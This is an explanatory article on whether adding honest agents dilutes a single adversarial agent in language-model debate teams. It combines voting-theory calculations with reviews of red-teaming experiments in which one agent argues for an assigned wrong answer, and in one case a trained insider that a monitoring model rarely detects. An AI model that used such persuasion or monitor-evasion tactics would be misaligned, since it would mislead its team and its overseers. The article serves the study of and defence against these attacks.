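# Whether adding honest agents dilutes a single adversary in language-model teams

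## What dilution means and how it is measured

A language-model agent is a running copy of a large language model (a program trained to produce text) with instructions, a task and sometimes tools such as search or a file store. Developers often give several agents the same question and combine their answers, because agents that make different mistakes can outvote or correct the ones that are wrong. But a team, unlike a single agent, can be undermined by one member that is deliberately working toward a wrong answer, perhaps because an attacker slipped instructions into its prompt or because an outside party with its own aims supplied it.

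Adding honest agents may reduce the harm a single adversary does, because the adversary falls from a third of a team of three to a thirtieth of a team of thirty. Whether the harm does shrink depends on how the agents communicate and how they make decisions. The answer also depends, more than is ideal, on which comparison the experimenter makes.

### How a team debates and votes

Most of the experiments build on multiagent debate, which Du, Li and colleagues proposed in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Each agent first answers the question alone and gives its reasoning. A script then copies the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. This repeats for a set number of rounds, with the latest answers passed on each time. Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies of one ChatGPT model for two rounds.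 On arithmetic with six numbers, a single agent got 67% right, three agents that voted without talking got 69%, and three that debated got 82%. Nearly all of the gain came from agents reading one another's answers, which is also how an adversary can influence the rest of the team.

In that first version the agents usually converged on one answer by themselves. Later experimenters more often close with a majority vote, which *Debate or Vote* (2025) lists as a typical last step: the script counts the final-round answers, and the most common one becomes the team's answer. ("Majority" is loose. With four options on offer, an answer can win with fewer than half the votes.)

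### What the adversary may do

The adversary is often the same model as its team-mates, with a different prompt. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, ran three-round debates among three agents. They gave one agent a wrong answer, told it to convince the others, and reminded it after every round to keep to that answer. In the basic experiment, the honest agents got no warning. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, made the wrong answer by altering the correct one. They told the adversary to commit to it and argue for it briefly and plausibly, without checking or hedging.

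The adversary fills one place in the team, sends one message per round, and casts one vote if the team votes. It cannot alter the other agents' messages or the rules of the debate. Nilayam and colleagues also held it to the same output limit as the other agents, so that it could not win by writing more.

The adversary does not always follow its instruction, either. When Amayuelas and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a broad multiple-choice exam, the adversary gave the correct answer to 33% of the questions in the first round and 16% in the third. Any harm they measured there therefore came from an agent that acted as an adversary only part of the time. Nilayam and colleagues address this by repeating some analyses on only the questions where the adversary started with a wrong answer.

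### The penalty, and what counts as dilution

Write H(n) for the accuracy of an all-honest team of n agents, and A(n) for the accuracy of a team of the same size in which one member is the adversary. The adversary penalty is the difference between them, in percentage points:

P(n) = H(n) − A(n)

The team size n includes the adversary, so the attacked team has n − 1 honest agents. Dilution is a fall in the penalty P(n) as honest agents join a team with a single adversary. Proportional dilution, the exact form of the headcount intuition, means that P(n) falls as 1/n, so doubling the team halves the penalty and n × P(n) stays constant.

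Some invented numbers show why the definition needs both accuracies.

| Team size | All honest | One adversary | Penalty | Penalty under proportional dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 20 points |
| 9 | 85% | 65% | 20 points | 6.7 points |

Under attack, the team of nine answers 65% of questions correctly and the team of three answers 50%, so someone choosing a team size might reasonably pick nine. But the adversary lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points at either size. Larger teams score higher because they are better at the task, with or without an adversary.

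Debate often becomes more accurate as agents are added, even without an adversary. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), as all-honest teams grew from two agents to six, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 56.6% on a set of mathematics problems and from 66.6% to 70.2% on mathematics questions with images. A rise in accuracy under attack, such as Amayuelas and colleagues saw between two and six agents, therefore counts as dilution only after comparison with all-honest teams of the same sizes.

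Measuring the damage in percentage points is also a choice, and relative measures can suggest different conclusions. In the invented example, the adversary makes the team of three lose 29% of its correct answers and the team of nine lose 24%, which looks like mild dilution. But it also multiplies the smaller team's errors by 1.7 and the larger team's by 2.3, which looks like the opposite (own calculation). An advantage of percentage points is that they reflect the number of questions lost, which is what a user would notice.

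*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of the first kind. It runs the same five-agent team on the same task with and without the attack. Its attack success rate is the share of tasks solved in the clean run that the team gets wrong under attack. This sensibly excludes tasks that the team fails even without an attack. However, the rate counts only losses, so a team that lost ten tasks and gained ten others would have a positive attack success rate and a penalty of zero.

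Their figures for a single adversary rest on few tasks. The success rate was 14.81% when the adversary was assigned a wrong answer and 7.55% when it chose its own, which works out at about 8 tasks against 4 (own calculation). Small samples are also a problem for the table above. With 100 questions in each condition, the penalties at nine agents under no dilution (20 points) and proportional dilution (6.7 points) differ by 13 points, and the standard error on the change in penalty from three agents to nine is roughly 9 points (own calculation, treating the four accuracies as independent). Putting the same questions to every team and running each question several times both reduce that error, but an experiment of this size can easily miss real dilution.

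### Comparisons that change the answer

In the definition, the adversary replaces an honest member, as when an attacker takes control of an agent the team already relied on. An experimenter can instead add the adversary to an intact team and compare the resulting n agents with the original n − 1, which is closer to letting in a stranger. Replacement measures the loss of an honest agent as well as the harm the adversary does, so in a small team it will usually give a larger penalty than addition. In a large team, losing one honest agent matters little, so the two methods give similar results.

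Some experiments vary team size without measuring dilution. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) kept 20% of agents malicious as groups grew from 5 agents to 20, so the number of adversaries rose from one to four. Attack success fell slightly. This is encouraging for large groups in general, but the experiment never added honest agents while keeping a single adversary. In one test in *TodyComm* (2026), the number of reliable agents stayed fixed while adversaries joined, up to four for each reliable agent, and performance got worse. That result is evidence about a rising share of adversaries and has little bearing on dilution.

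In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) compared teams containing one saboteur with teams containing none, at several sizes, on two exercises in which agents rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival. They found minimal degradation at every size and wrote that deliberation "dilutes" the adversary's signal. This result should be read cautiously because they ran each condition three times, and the penalty was already minimal in the smallest team, which left little for extra members to dilute. Their score also measures something different from accuracy. It adds up how far each item is from its place in an expert ranking, so a saboteur can change it slightly without turning any right answer into a wrong one.

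A baseline that takes less compute is the first round of the attacked debate. Amayuelas and colleagues report the change in vote accuracy from the first round to the last. Agents give their first answers before reading each other's, so the change mostly reflects the discussion. But the adversary also votes in the first round, so both figures include the harm done by its vote, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that harm from the result.

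In their results for GPT-4o on a legal-reasoning test, the accuracy of the team's vote rose from 58.1% to 66.9% over the debate, so by this measure the adversary did no harm. Yet the two honest agents averaged 70% before the discussion and 75% after it. The team's vote was less accurate than the honest agents both times because it included the adversary's wrong vote throughout.

Dilution can be measured by the team's vote, which is what the user receives, or by the accuracy of each honest agent, which is a better measure of persuasion. The two can differ widely. Liu and colleagues tested a harsher case than a lone adversary, with three of five agents colluding and an orchestrator (a separate agent that reads all the responses and decides) in place of the vote. The final answer was wrong on 28.30% of the tasks that the clean team had got right, but only 3.26% of the honest agents who began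 with a correct answer switched to a wrong one. Either figure alone could mislead, because the low switching rate makes the team look safe and the wrong final answers might be blamed on persuasion, which was rare.

One can also count only the honest members' votes, which shows what they would have decided among themselves after hearing the adversary. In a team of three, this leaves two voters, so every disagreement is a tie and the tie-breaking rule decides the result.

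Adding agents may also change the discussion itself. For debates of five or more agents, Du and colleagues had the model summarise the other agents' responses before passing them on, because the full text had become too long. A summary might weaken an adversary's argument or make it clearer. Either way, a large team with summaries differs from a small team in more than size.

### The flip rate

Accuracy is an average, and it can stand still while the answers underneath it move. Nilayam and colleagues ran teams made up of copies of GPT-4.1 on hard mathematics problems, with and without an adversary. The honest agents finished with the same number of correct answers in both conditions, 1,173. But there were 78 cases where the clean team's agent ended right and the attacked team's ended wrong, and 78 the other way round. In some debates the adversary fixed the others on its wrong answer. In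 others its presence seems to have stopped honest agents from talking themselves out of a correct one. (Two clean runs would presumably disagree on some problems as well, so not all of the 156 need be the adversary's doing.)

For a study of teams that mix different models, the same researchers devised the flip rate. Among questions that every honest agent answers correctly before the debate, it is the share on which at least one honest agent is wrong at the end. Gains on other questions therefore cannot offset these errors. In teams of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, one adversary raised the flip rate from 13.6% to 30.8%. With GPT-4.1 on the same problems, it rose only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

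Flip rates start well above zero because honest agents also argue one another out of correct answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that models frequently did this in debates with no adversary. A flip rate is therefore of little use for judging an attack without the rate for an all-honest team to compare it with.

Nilayam and colleagues also use the phrase "adversarial penalty", but they mean the rise in the share of answer changes that end in a wrong answer. In the Llama teams, that share was 89.1% without an adversary and 87.2% with one, even though the flip rate more than doubled. The share was already so high without an adversary that it had little room to rise.

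The flip rate counts every question on which at least one honest agent gives up a correct answer, so it rises with the number of honest agents even if none becomes easier to persuade. Suppose that each honest agent has a susceptibility of 5%, meaning a 5% chance of giving up a correct answer after reading the adversary, and that the agents flip independently. The flip rate is then 9.8% with two honest agents and 33.7% with eight (own calculation), although a vote among the eight and the adversary would produce a wrong answer on fewer than one in a thousand such questions. Susceptibility per agent is therefore a safer measure for comparing teams of different sizes. The number of honest agents also affects the Llama comparison. The clean teams had three honest agents who could flip and the attacked teams had only two, so the rise from 13.6% to 30.8% probably understates the adversary's effect.

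### Four routes of influence

An adversary can lower these scores through its vote and through messages that change how honest agents vote. The effect of its messages depends on how much weight honest agents give to one voice against many, which need not match the adversary's share of the team. Where agents build something together, or must all agree before they act, a single member may be able to redirect or block the work however many others there are. Adding honest agents reduces the influence of the adversary's vote almost by arithmetic, but it isn't guaranteed to weaken the adversary's messages or its ability to redirect or block work.

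## One wrong vote among many, without discussion

If the agents answer without reading each other's answers and then vote, the adversary can do harm only through its own vote. A short calculation gives the size of that harm, which is a useful baseline for the experiments on debate, where an adversary can also argue.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The calculation starts from a result that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. Voters choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each voter picks the right answer with the same probability p, which is above one half. The voters are also independent, so whether one is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that a majority vote among an odd number of voters is right increases with the number of voters and approaches 1.

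In a team of n = 2m + 1 honest agents, the vote is right when at least m + 1 of them are right. Adding up the binomial probabilities of those outcomes gives the team's accuracy:

H(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), for k from m + 1 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from n. If each agent is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time with three agents, 90.1% with nine and 97.4% with 21 (own calculation).

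*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) proves the result by adding two voters at a time. The new pair can change the outcome only if the existing margin is one vote. If the right answer is behind by one, two correct votes make it win, and if it is ahead by one, two wrong votes make it lose. The first change is more likely than the second whenever p is above one half. The gain in accuracy is C(n, m) · [p(1 − p)]^(m+1) · (2p − 1). At p = 0.7, going from three agents to five adds 5.3 percentage points (own calculation).

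*Debate or Vote* applies the same assumptions to language-model agents and derives a lower bound on the accuracy of their majority vote. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that the binomial formula is exact when one fixed model answers the same two-option question repeatedly, with the same prompt and settings. But p is then the model's chance of getting that particular question right, which can be far from its average score on a test.

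### Giving one seat to an adversary

In an appendix, Amayuelas and colleagues work out what happens when one of the n agents always votes for the wrong answer. The right answer still needs m + 1 votes, but only 2m agents can supply them:

A(n) = Σ C(2m, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(2m−k), for k from m + 1 to 2m

In the paper's worked example, each honest agent is right 80% of the time, and three of them voting together are right 89.6% of the time. If an adversary replaces one of the three, both remaining agents have to be right, and accuracy drops by 25.6 points to 64%, well below the 80% that one honest agent achieves alone. The example uses the right voting threshold, although the paper's printed formula starts the sum one vote too low for odd-sized teams.

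Subtracting one sum from the other gives the penalty at any size, but there is a quicker way that also explains why it shrinks. Think of both teams as the same 2m honest agents plus one last seat, which an honest agent holds in the clean team and the adversary holds in the attacked one. If the 2m agents favour either answer, they do so by at least two votes, and the last vote cannot change the result. It decides only when they split evenly, m against m. Even then, the two teams reach different results only if the honest agent in the last seat would have voted correctly, which has probability p. So the penalty is

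P(n) = p · C(2m, m) · p^m · (1 − p)^m

With m = 1 and p = 0.8, this is 0.8 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.256, as before.

*The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) defines a voter's power as the probability that their vote decides the outcome. The adversary penalty is therefore the voting power of one agent multiplied by the accuracy of the honest agent that the adversary replaces.

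When agents differ in accuracy, the loss depends on which one the adversary replaces. In an example from Amayuelas and colleagues, three agents are right 75%, 80% and 85% of the time, and the team's accuracy falls from 89.75% to 60% when an adversary replaces the best one. Replacing the weakest agent would have lowered accuracy by 21.75 points instead of 29.75 (own calculation).

All of this assumes that the team counts the adversary's vote like any other. On a two-option question, a voter known to be always wrong is as informative as one known to be always right, because the team can reverse its vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that the best voting rule for independent voters gives a negative weight to anyone who is right less than half the time. A team that had identified its adversary could therefore use the adversary's vote to make more accurate decisions,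 at least until the adversary changed its behaviour.

### How fast the penalty falls

The table applies the formulas to honest agents that are each right 70% of the time (own calculation).

| Team size | All honest | One adversary | Penalty | Penalty under proportional dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 49.0% | 29.4 points | 29.4 points |
| 5 | 83.7% | 65.2% | 18.5 points | 17.6 points |
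| 7 | 87.4% | 74.4% | 13.0 points | 12.6 points |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.6% | 9.5 points | 9.8 points |
| 15 | 95.0% | 90.7% | 4.3 points | 5.9 points |
| 21 | 97.4% | 95.2% | 2.2 points | 4.2 points |

As the team grows, the penalty from one wrong vote at first falls slightly more slowly than 1/n. It roughly matches 1/n at nine agents, and at 21 it is only about half of what 1/n would predict. So for independent voters of this quality, assuming that the penalty shrinks in proportion to team size is about right for small teams and too pessimistic for large ones.

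Growing from n − 2 agents to n multiplies the penalty by 4p(1 − p) × (n − 2)/(n − 1). The fraction approaches 1 as the team grows, so by itself it would give slower and slower dilution. But 4p(1 − p), which is 0.84 at p = 0.7, applies equally at every step. A step shrinks the penalty faster than proportional dilution would once n exceeds 1/(2p − 1)² (own calculation). At p = 0.7 this first happens with the step from five agents to seven, and by nine agents the faster steps have made up for the slow start. With weaker agents the threshold is much higher, at 25 agents for p = 0.6 and 100 for p = 0.55. At p = 0.6, a team of 21 still has a penalty of 7.0 points, where proportional dilution would leave 4.1.

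Going from three agents to five raises the attacked team's accuracy by 16.2 points, to 65.2%, and the all-honest team's by about a third as much. With five agents, the attacked team is still less accurate than a single honest agent, and it needs seven to do better.

The adversary's relative effect never becomes negligible. At p = 0.7, it multiplies the team's error rate by 2.4 with three agents and by 1.8 with 21, and the multiple stays above about 1.7 however large the team gets (own calculation). The accuracy loss in percentage points still shrinks toward zero, because errors become rare as the team grows.

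If the honest agents are only guessing (p = 0.5), the factor 4p(1 − p) equals 1 and no longer speeds the decline. The penalty is then half the probability that 2m coin tosses split evenly. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) retraces the British scientist Lionel Penrose's calculation of how often a single vote decides the outcome in this case. For N voters, the probability is close to √(2/(πN)). It falls as 1/√N, so halving the penalty takes four times as many agents. The penalty is 8.1 points in a team of 25 and still 4.0 in a team of 101 (own calculation).

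Coin-tossing voters are an extreme case. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) found that the chance of a decisive vote falls roughly as 1/n in real elections, where the expected margin varies from one contest to the next. A test that mixes easy and hard questions may follow that pattern more closely than the one in the table.

The penalty also shrinks as the team grows when each agent is right less than half the time. If each agent is right 30% of the time, going from three agents to nine reduces the penalty from 12.6 points to 4.1, and the all-honest team's accuracy from 21.6% to 9.9% (own calculation). The adversary has fewer correct decisions to overturn because the larger honest team already chooses the wrong answer more often.

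### Even teams, ties and more than two options

An even number of voters can tie. If a coin toss settles ties, an even team is exactly as accurate as an odd team with one agent fewer, as Sasahara and colleagues note, so adding a fourth honest agent to a clean team of three does not improve its accuracy. If one of the three is an adversary, adding an honest agent lowers the penalty at p = 0.7 from 29.4 points to 22.05, which is exactly three quarters as large. At every team size, the drop in the penalty from an odd team to the next even one follows proportional dilution exactly, and adding one more honest agent then multiplies the penalty by 4p(1 − p) (own calculation).

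If a tie counts as a failure instead, the penalty rises from 29.4 points with three agents to 30.9 with four, then falls to 18.5 with five (own calculation). An experimenter who compared only teams of three and four could conclude that adding honest agents increases the penalty.

The tie rule probably affected the experiment in which Amayuelas and colleagues varied the team from two agents to six. Their team of two, one honest agent and one adversary, scored close to zero. If ties had been decided by coin toss and the adversary had not persuaded the honest agent, the team would have scored about half the honest agent's accuracy. Part of the improvement in larger teams may therefore come from avoiding a tie that the honest agent could not win.

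The coin-toss model also shows how adding an adversary to an intact team differs from replacing an honest agent with one. When two honest agents are each right 70% of the time, adding an adversary lowers the team's accuracy from 70% to 49%, a loss of 21 points. Replacing one of three such agents with an adversary lowers accuracy by 29.4 points. The loss from addition is 71% of the loss from replacement at every odd team size, so both losses shrink at the same rate as the team grows (own calculation).

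List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved that the jury theorem also holds for questions with more than two options, where the most common answer wins. Each voter need only be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. In one of their examples, voters choose among five options, picking the right one 35% of the time, the most popular wrong one 20% and each of the other three 15%. The right answer wins outright with probability 0.506 among 11 voters and 0.883 among 51, although most individual votes are wrong.

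Extra options also help against an adversary, because honest mistakes scatter and give it less support. Suppose honest agents are right 70% of the time, their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers, and ties are settled at random. With four options, the penalty is 24.3 points at three agents and 11.2 at five, compared with 29.4 and 18.5 with two options (own calculation). The four-option penalty falls faster than 1/n from the start. This advantage disappears if the honest agents that err all choose the same tempting answer and the adversary votes for it too, because the contest is then effectively between two options. An adversary that knew the common mistake would vote for it.

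### No persuasion and independent errors

Two of the assumptions behind these figures don't hold in real teams. The first is that agents don't persuade each other. In a debate, each honest agent the adversary persuades adds a wrong vote and removes a possible right one. In a team of five at p = 0.7, an adversary that always persuaded one honest agent would lower accuracy from 65.2% to 34.3% (own calculation).

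The other assumption is that errors are independent, but keeping the agents apart does not guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes causal independence, where voters do not influence each other, from probabilistic independence, and stresses that neither implies the other.

The first-round votes in the experiments of Amayuelas and colleagues, cast before any discussion, can be used to check whether honest agents err independently. On TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, the two honest copies of Llama 3 8B were right 49.4% and 47.6% of the time, and the adversary almost never was. If the honest agents had erred independently, both would have been right on 23.5% of the questions, yet the team's vote was right on 37%. Some of the gap may come from three-way ties that happened to go to the right answer. But the reported agreement rates imply that the two honest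 agents gave the same answer about 60% of the time, which is possible only if both were right on at least 28% of the questions (own calculation). In a team of three, this overlap limits the damage, since both honest agents must be right to outvote the adversary. In a larger team, additional copies may repeat a shared mistake instead of outvoting it.

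## How one agent's arguments reach the whole team

An adversary has one vote regardless of team size, but in an open debate every honest agent reads what it writes. Adding an honest agent therefore adds both a vote the adversary must overcome and a reader it may persuade. Reaching the extra reader takes the adversary no extra effort, because every agent receives the same message.

### Counting readers as well as votes

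Suppose that each honest agent is right with probability p before it reads the adversary's message, and that its susceptibility is s. After reading, it is right with probability p(1 − s). An all-honest team casts, on average, a share p of its votes for the right answer. Putting an adversary in one of the n seats lowers that share by

p/n + ps × (n − 1)/n

The term p/n is the loss from replacing one agent with the adversary. It equals the right vote that agent would have cast, averaged over the team, so it shrinks as the team grows. The term ps × (n − 1)/n is the loss from the adversary's message, and it grows toward ps as the team grows. With p = 0.8 and s = 0.25, the replacement lowers the share of right votes in a team of three by 26.7 percentage points, and the message lowers it by another 13.3. In a team of nine, the reductions are 8.9 points from the replacement and 17.8 from the message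 (own calculation).

The binomial sum for a silent adversary still converts vote shares into accuracy, with p(1 − s) in place of p. The table uses the same values, two answer options and independent agents (own calculation).

| Team size | All honest | Adversary only votes | Adversary also persuades | Penalty with persuasion | Penalty under proportional dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 64% | 36% | 53.6 points | 53.6 points |
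| 5 | 94% | 82% | 48% | 46.7 points | 32.2 points |
| 7 | 97% | 90% | 54% | 42.2 points | 23.0 points |
| 9 | 98% | 94% | 59% | 38.6 points | 17.9 points |

If the adversary only votes, growing the team from three agents to nine cuts the penalty from 25.6 points to 3.7. If it also persuades a quarter of the honest agents that were right, the same growth cuts the penalty by little more than a quarter, and nearly all of what remains comes from the adversary's message. Larger teams eventually recover because 60% of their honest agents are still right after reading the message, but the recovery is slow. With 21 agents the penalty is still 24.4 points, whereas proportional dilution would have reduced it to 7.7 (own calculation).

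The recovery depends on p(1 − s) staying above one half. Below that, an honest agent is more likely to be wrong than right after reading the adversary, and the jury theorem works in reverse, so a majority of such agents becomes more likely to be wrong as their number grows. At p = 0.8, this happens once susceptibility exceeds 37.5%. If s is 50%, a team of three scores 16% and a team of nine scores 17%, while all-honest teams of those sizes score 90% and 98%. The penalty therefore rises from 73.6 points to 80.7 (own calculation).

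More answer options help the team somewhat, since the right answer then only has to beat the adversary's answer. With four options and honest mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, the turning point at p = 0.8 rises from 37.5% to about 46% (own calculation).

Two of the model's assumptions may not hold. It treats each reader's reaction as independent, but a single argument may persuade every copy of a language model on the same question. It also keeps s fixed as the team grows, but an agent may be harder to persuade when it reads eight honest answers alongside the adversary's than when it reads one honest answer. The experiments on team size mainly test this second assumption.

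### Who gave way in 2024

Amayuelas and colleagues measured the combined effect of the adversary's vote and messages on five models that have since been superseded: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the small open models Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 14B and Yi 1.5 9B. Each team had three agents running on the same model, which gave their first answers in round one and exchanged messages in each of the next two rounds. The researchers used 100 questions each from TruthfulQA, a broad exam called MMLU, a set of medical entrance questions and a legal-reasoning test, with five repeats.

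The table gives the change in the accuracy of the team's vote between the first round and the last, in percentage points.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |

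Most of this change came from the discussion. The accuracy of GPT-3.5's honest agents on TruthfulQA also fell, from 55.5% before the debate to 28.3% after it, a net loss of about half their correct answers (own calculation). By the last round, 63% of them gave the same answer as the adversary.

In 14 of the 16 combinations of test and weaker model, honest agents ended up choosing the adversary's answer more often than the right one, though the margin was small in a few cases (own calculation). If those proportions had held in larger teams, adding honest agents of the same kind would have made the team's vote less likely to be right.

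GPT-4o's honest agents resisted the adversary better than the other models' did. On TruthfulQA, their accuracy fell only from 66.6% to 65.3%, and they agreed with the adversary less over the debate. On MMLU, some of this resistance could be only apparent, since the GPT-4o adversary often gave the right answer. But on TruthfulQA the adversary was right on only 11% of questions in the first round and 4% in the last, so the honest agents were reading mostly wrong answers and mostly keeping their own. GPT-4o's final accuracy was still lower than in an all-honest debate, as it was for every model. This is expected when one of three votes is nearly always wrong.

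Susceptibility also depends on how convincing the argument is. In a further test, Amayuelas and colleagues let the adversary draft several arguments and send the one that a separate model judged most convincing. GPT-3.5's drop on TruthfulQA grew to 32.4 points, and GPT-4o went from a small gain to a loss of 5.0 points. Warning the honest agents that some participants might be trying to confuse them generally helped, but not with every model.

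### Isolating the message

Comparing results with and without conversation, while keeping the bad vote in both, is a cleaner way to measure what talking adds. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with an agent that was misinformed instead of malicious. In one condition, three agents debated and voted after one of them had read a false passage that pointed to a wrong answer. In the other, three separate samples of the same model answered alone, one of them after reading the same passage, and a script took the majority answer.

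With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly more accurate than the silent vote. On moral judgments, debate was 7 to 12 points less accurate for all three models tested (Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B). In the silent vote, the majority outvoted the misinformed sample, but in debate the misinformed agent persuaded some of its team-mates. On the other tasks its message did little extra damage, so the persuasion term in the model can be close to zero for some questions and sizeable for others.

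Becker and colleagues also looked at why the misinformed agent was influential. They found that it disagreed with its team-mates far more often than an ordinary peer did, and so had more chances to change their answers. An honest agent that disagreed with it was no more likely to adopt its answer than that of any other team-mate it disagreed with. Agents switched to the misinformed agent's answer between 0.17 and 0.53 times per debate, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 times for an ordinary peer's. An adversary that sticks to a wrong answer would have the same advantage, probably to a greater degree, because this misinformed agent opened with the intended wrong answer in only 30% to 64% of debates.

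A more capable adversary can do much more damage. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) put one insider, trained to persuade, among three honest copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. On 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the insider lowered the team's accuracy from 69% to 25%. The strongest earlier attack they tried lowered it to 43%.

Only the honest agents' final answers counted in this experiment's vote, so the whole loss of 44 points came from messages. Finding the insider and discarding its vote at the end would not have helped. The insider was also hard to detect. A language model monitoring the debates flagged it in 13% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier attack.

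Ju and colleagues report that the attack also worked in larger groups without retraining. This is evidence against relying on numbers alone to protect a team, although an attack can still work in a larger group but be weaker there. Training the honest agents on examples of the attack largely stopped it. In the terms of the model, this defence lowers s and leaves n unchanged. The setting favours the insider, which had records of the team's past debates and knew the honest agents' instructions.

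### Adding honest agents to the debate

Amayuelas and colleagues varied team size from two agents to six on TruthfulQA, always with one adversary and three rounds. Final accuracy rose with team size, but accuracy fell from round to round at every size, and by a similar proportion. They took this as a sign that the adversary persuades its teammates however many there are, and concluded that the number of agents has a limited effect.

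The reader-count model gives almost the same result. With p = 0.8 and s = 0.25, persuasion lowers the team's accuracy by 28 points at three agents, 34 at five, 36 at seven and 35 at nine. These drops are 44%, 42%, 40% and 37% of the accuracy before discussion (own calculation). We should therefore expect a steady fall across rounds if each added reader is about as easy to persuade as the last.

But the total penalty in the same model shrinks from 53.6 points to 38.6, because the adversary's own vote counts for less. The steady fall is therefore evidence that the message was not diluted, but much weaker evidence about the adversary's overall effect. The comparison with all-honest debate could settle that second question, but it covers only teams of three.

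The same gap weakens the conclusion about messages, because some of the decline across rounds might have happened without an adversary. The attacked debates don't show whether that part of the decline gets larger or smaller as the team grows. Five honest agents have more chances than a smaller group both to mislead and to correct one another.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report in *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*) that one persuasive agent lowers a team's accuracy by 10% to 40%, and that more agents or more rounds do not reliably help. Amayuelas and colleagues had already reported a range of 10% to almost 40%. Both papers also test choosing the best of several arguments, giving the adversary retrieved background material, and warning the honest agents in their prompts. Because the papers overlap so closely, it is safer to count them as one finding than to treat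 the later one as a replication.

Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *When Allies Turn Foes*, reached the opposite conclusion about team size. They set one adversary against one to five honest agents and gave them 100 questions from three multiple-choice tests of general, medical and everyday knowledge. Their adversary argued for its assigned wrong answer about 96% of the time, more reliably than the GPT-4o adversary. The table shows the change in accuracy from the first round to the third, in percentage points.

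| Honest agents | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −58 | −52 | −58 | −14 |
| 2 | −45 | −32 | −31 | −5 |
| 3 | −34 | −13 | −16 | −2 |
| 4 | −25 | −5 | −7 | −2 |
| 5 | −17 | −8 | −6 | −5 |

For GPT-3.5, the fall shrank from 58 points in a team of two to 17 in a team of six, close to the 19 expected if it were proportional to 1/n. For GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, it shrank faster than that (own calculation). QwQ-32B had so few points to lose that its results give little evidence about the effect of team size.

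Accuracy probably fell less in larger teams because each honest agent was harder to persuade, rather than because the adversary had a smaller share of the vote. The figures seem to cover only the honest agents' answers. With one honest agent and one adversary, accuracy fell by 58 points, so it must have started at 58% or higher. A vote between the two could hardly start above 50%, even with a coin toss to settle ties, because the adversary is almost always wrong. If honest agents had been equally susceptible at every team size, their accuracy would have fallen about as far in large teams as in small ones, but it fell much less.

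Zhang and colleagues' own index of resistance also rose with team size for all four models, with some dips. The index combines how rarely honest agents adopt the adversary's answer with how late they first do so, and it leaves out agents that held that answer from the start. Because it averages over agents, adding honest agents does not automatically raise it.

The age of the models can't fully explain why one experiment found a steady fall and the other a shrinking one, because GPT-3.5 shows the shrinking pattern clearly. The questions may matter more. TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions, so an adversary there often argues for an answer the honest agents were already somewhat likely to give. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary knowledge questions, and their teams resisted less well on questions involving social stereotypes and on puzzles set in long stories. For GPT-4.1-mini, the resistance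 index was 0.81 on the knowledge questions, 0.70 on the stereotype questions and 0.67 on the puzzles.

The order of speaking also differed. In the 2024 debates, every agent replied to the previous round's answers. In the experiments in the table above, agents spoke in turn after the first round, so a later speaker could read how honest team-mates had just responded to the adversary. Speaking in turn doesn't obviously help the team. When Zhang and colleagues compared protocols, teams resisted the adversary best when agents replied simultaneously and worst when they spoke in turn from the start, which meant some heard the adversary before committing to their own answer.

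Neither experiment is large. GPT-4.1-mini fell 5 points with four honest agents and 8 with five, but with 100 questions, that is a difference of three questions. The broad decline in the table is far too large to be due to chance, but its exact shape, including whether it is faster than 1/n, is unreliable. The figures also measure changes between rounds, so at every team size they include the honest agents' effects on one another's answers.

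### More rounds of debate

In the model, giving a doubtful team more time to talk can lower its accuracy, because each round exposes the honest agents to the adversary's argument again. If each exchange persuades a quarter of the agents that are still right, and nobody switches back, honest accuracy falls from 80% to 60% after one exchange and to 45%, below the turning point, after two. A team of nine under attack scores 59% after the first exchange and 26% after the second (own calculation).

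In the longest test of this, Amayuelas and colleagues let three agents debate TruthfulQA questions for up to nine rounds. Honest agents that had moved to the wrong answer stayed there, and additional rounds often made the results worse. With one adversary among three agents, a single conversion gives the wrong answer a majority. The remaining honest agent then faces two opponents, one of which has honest instructions and gives its own reasons.

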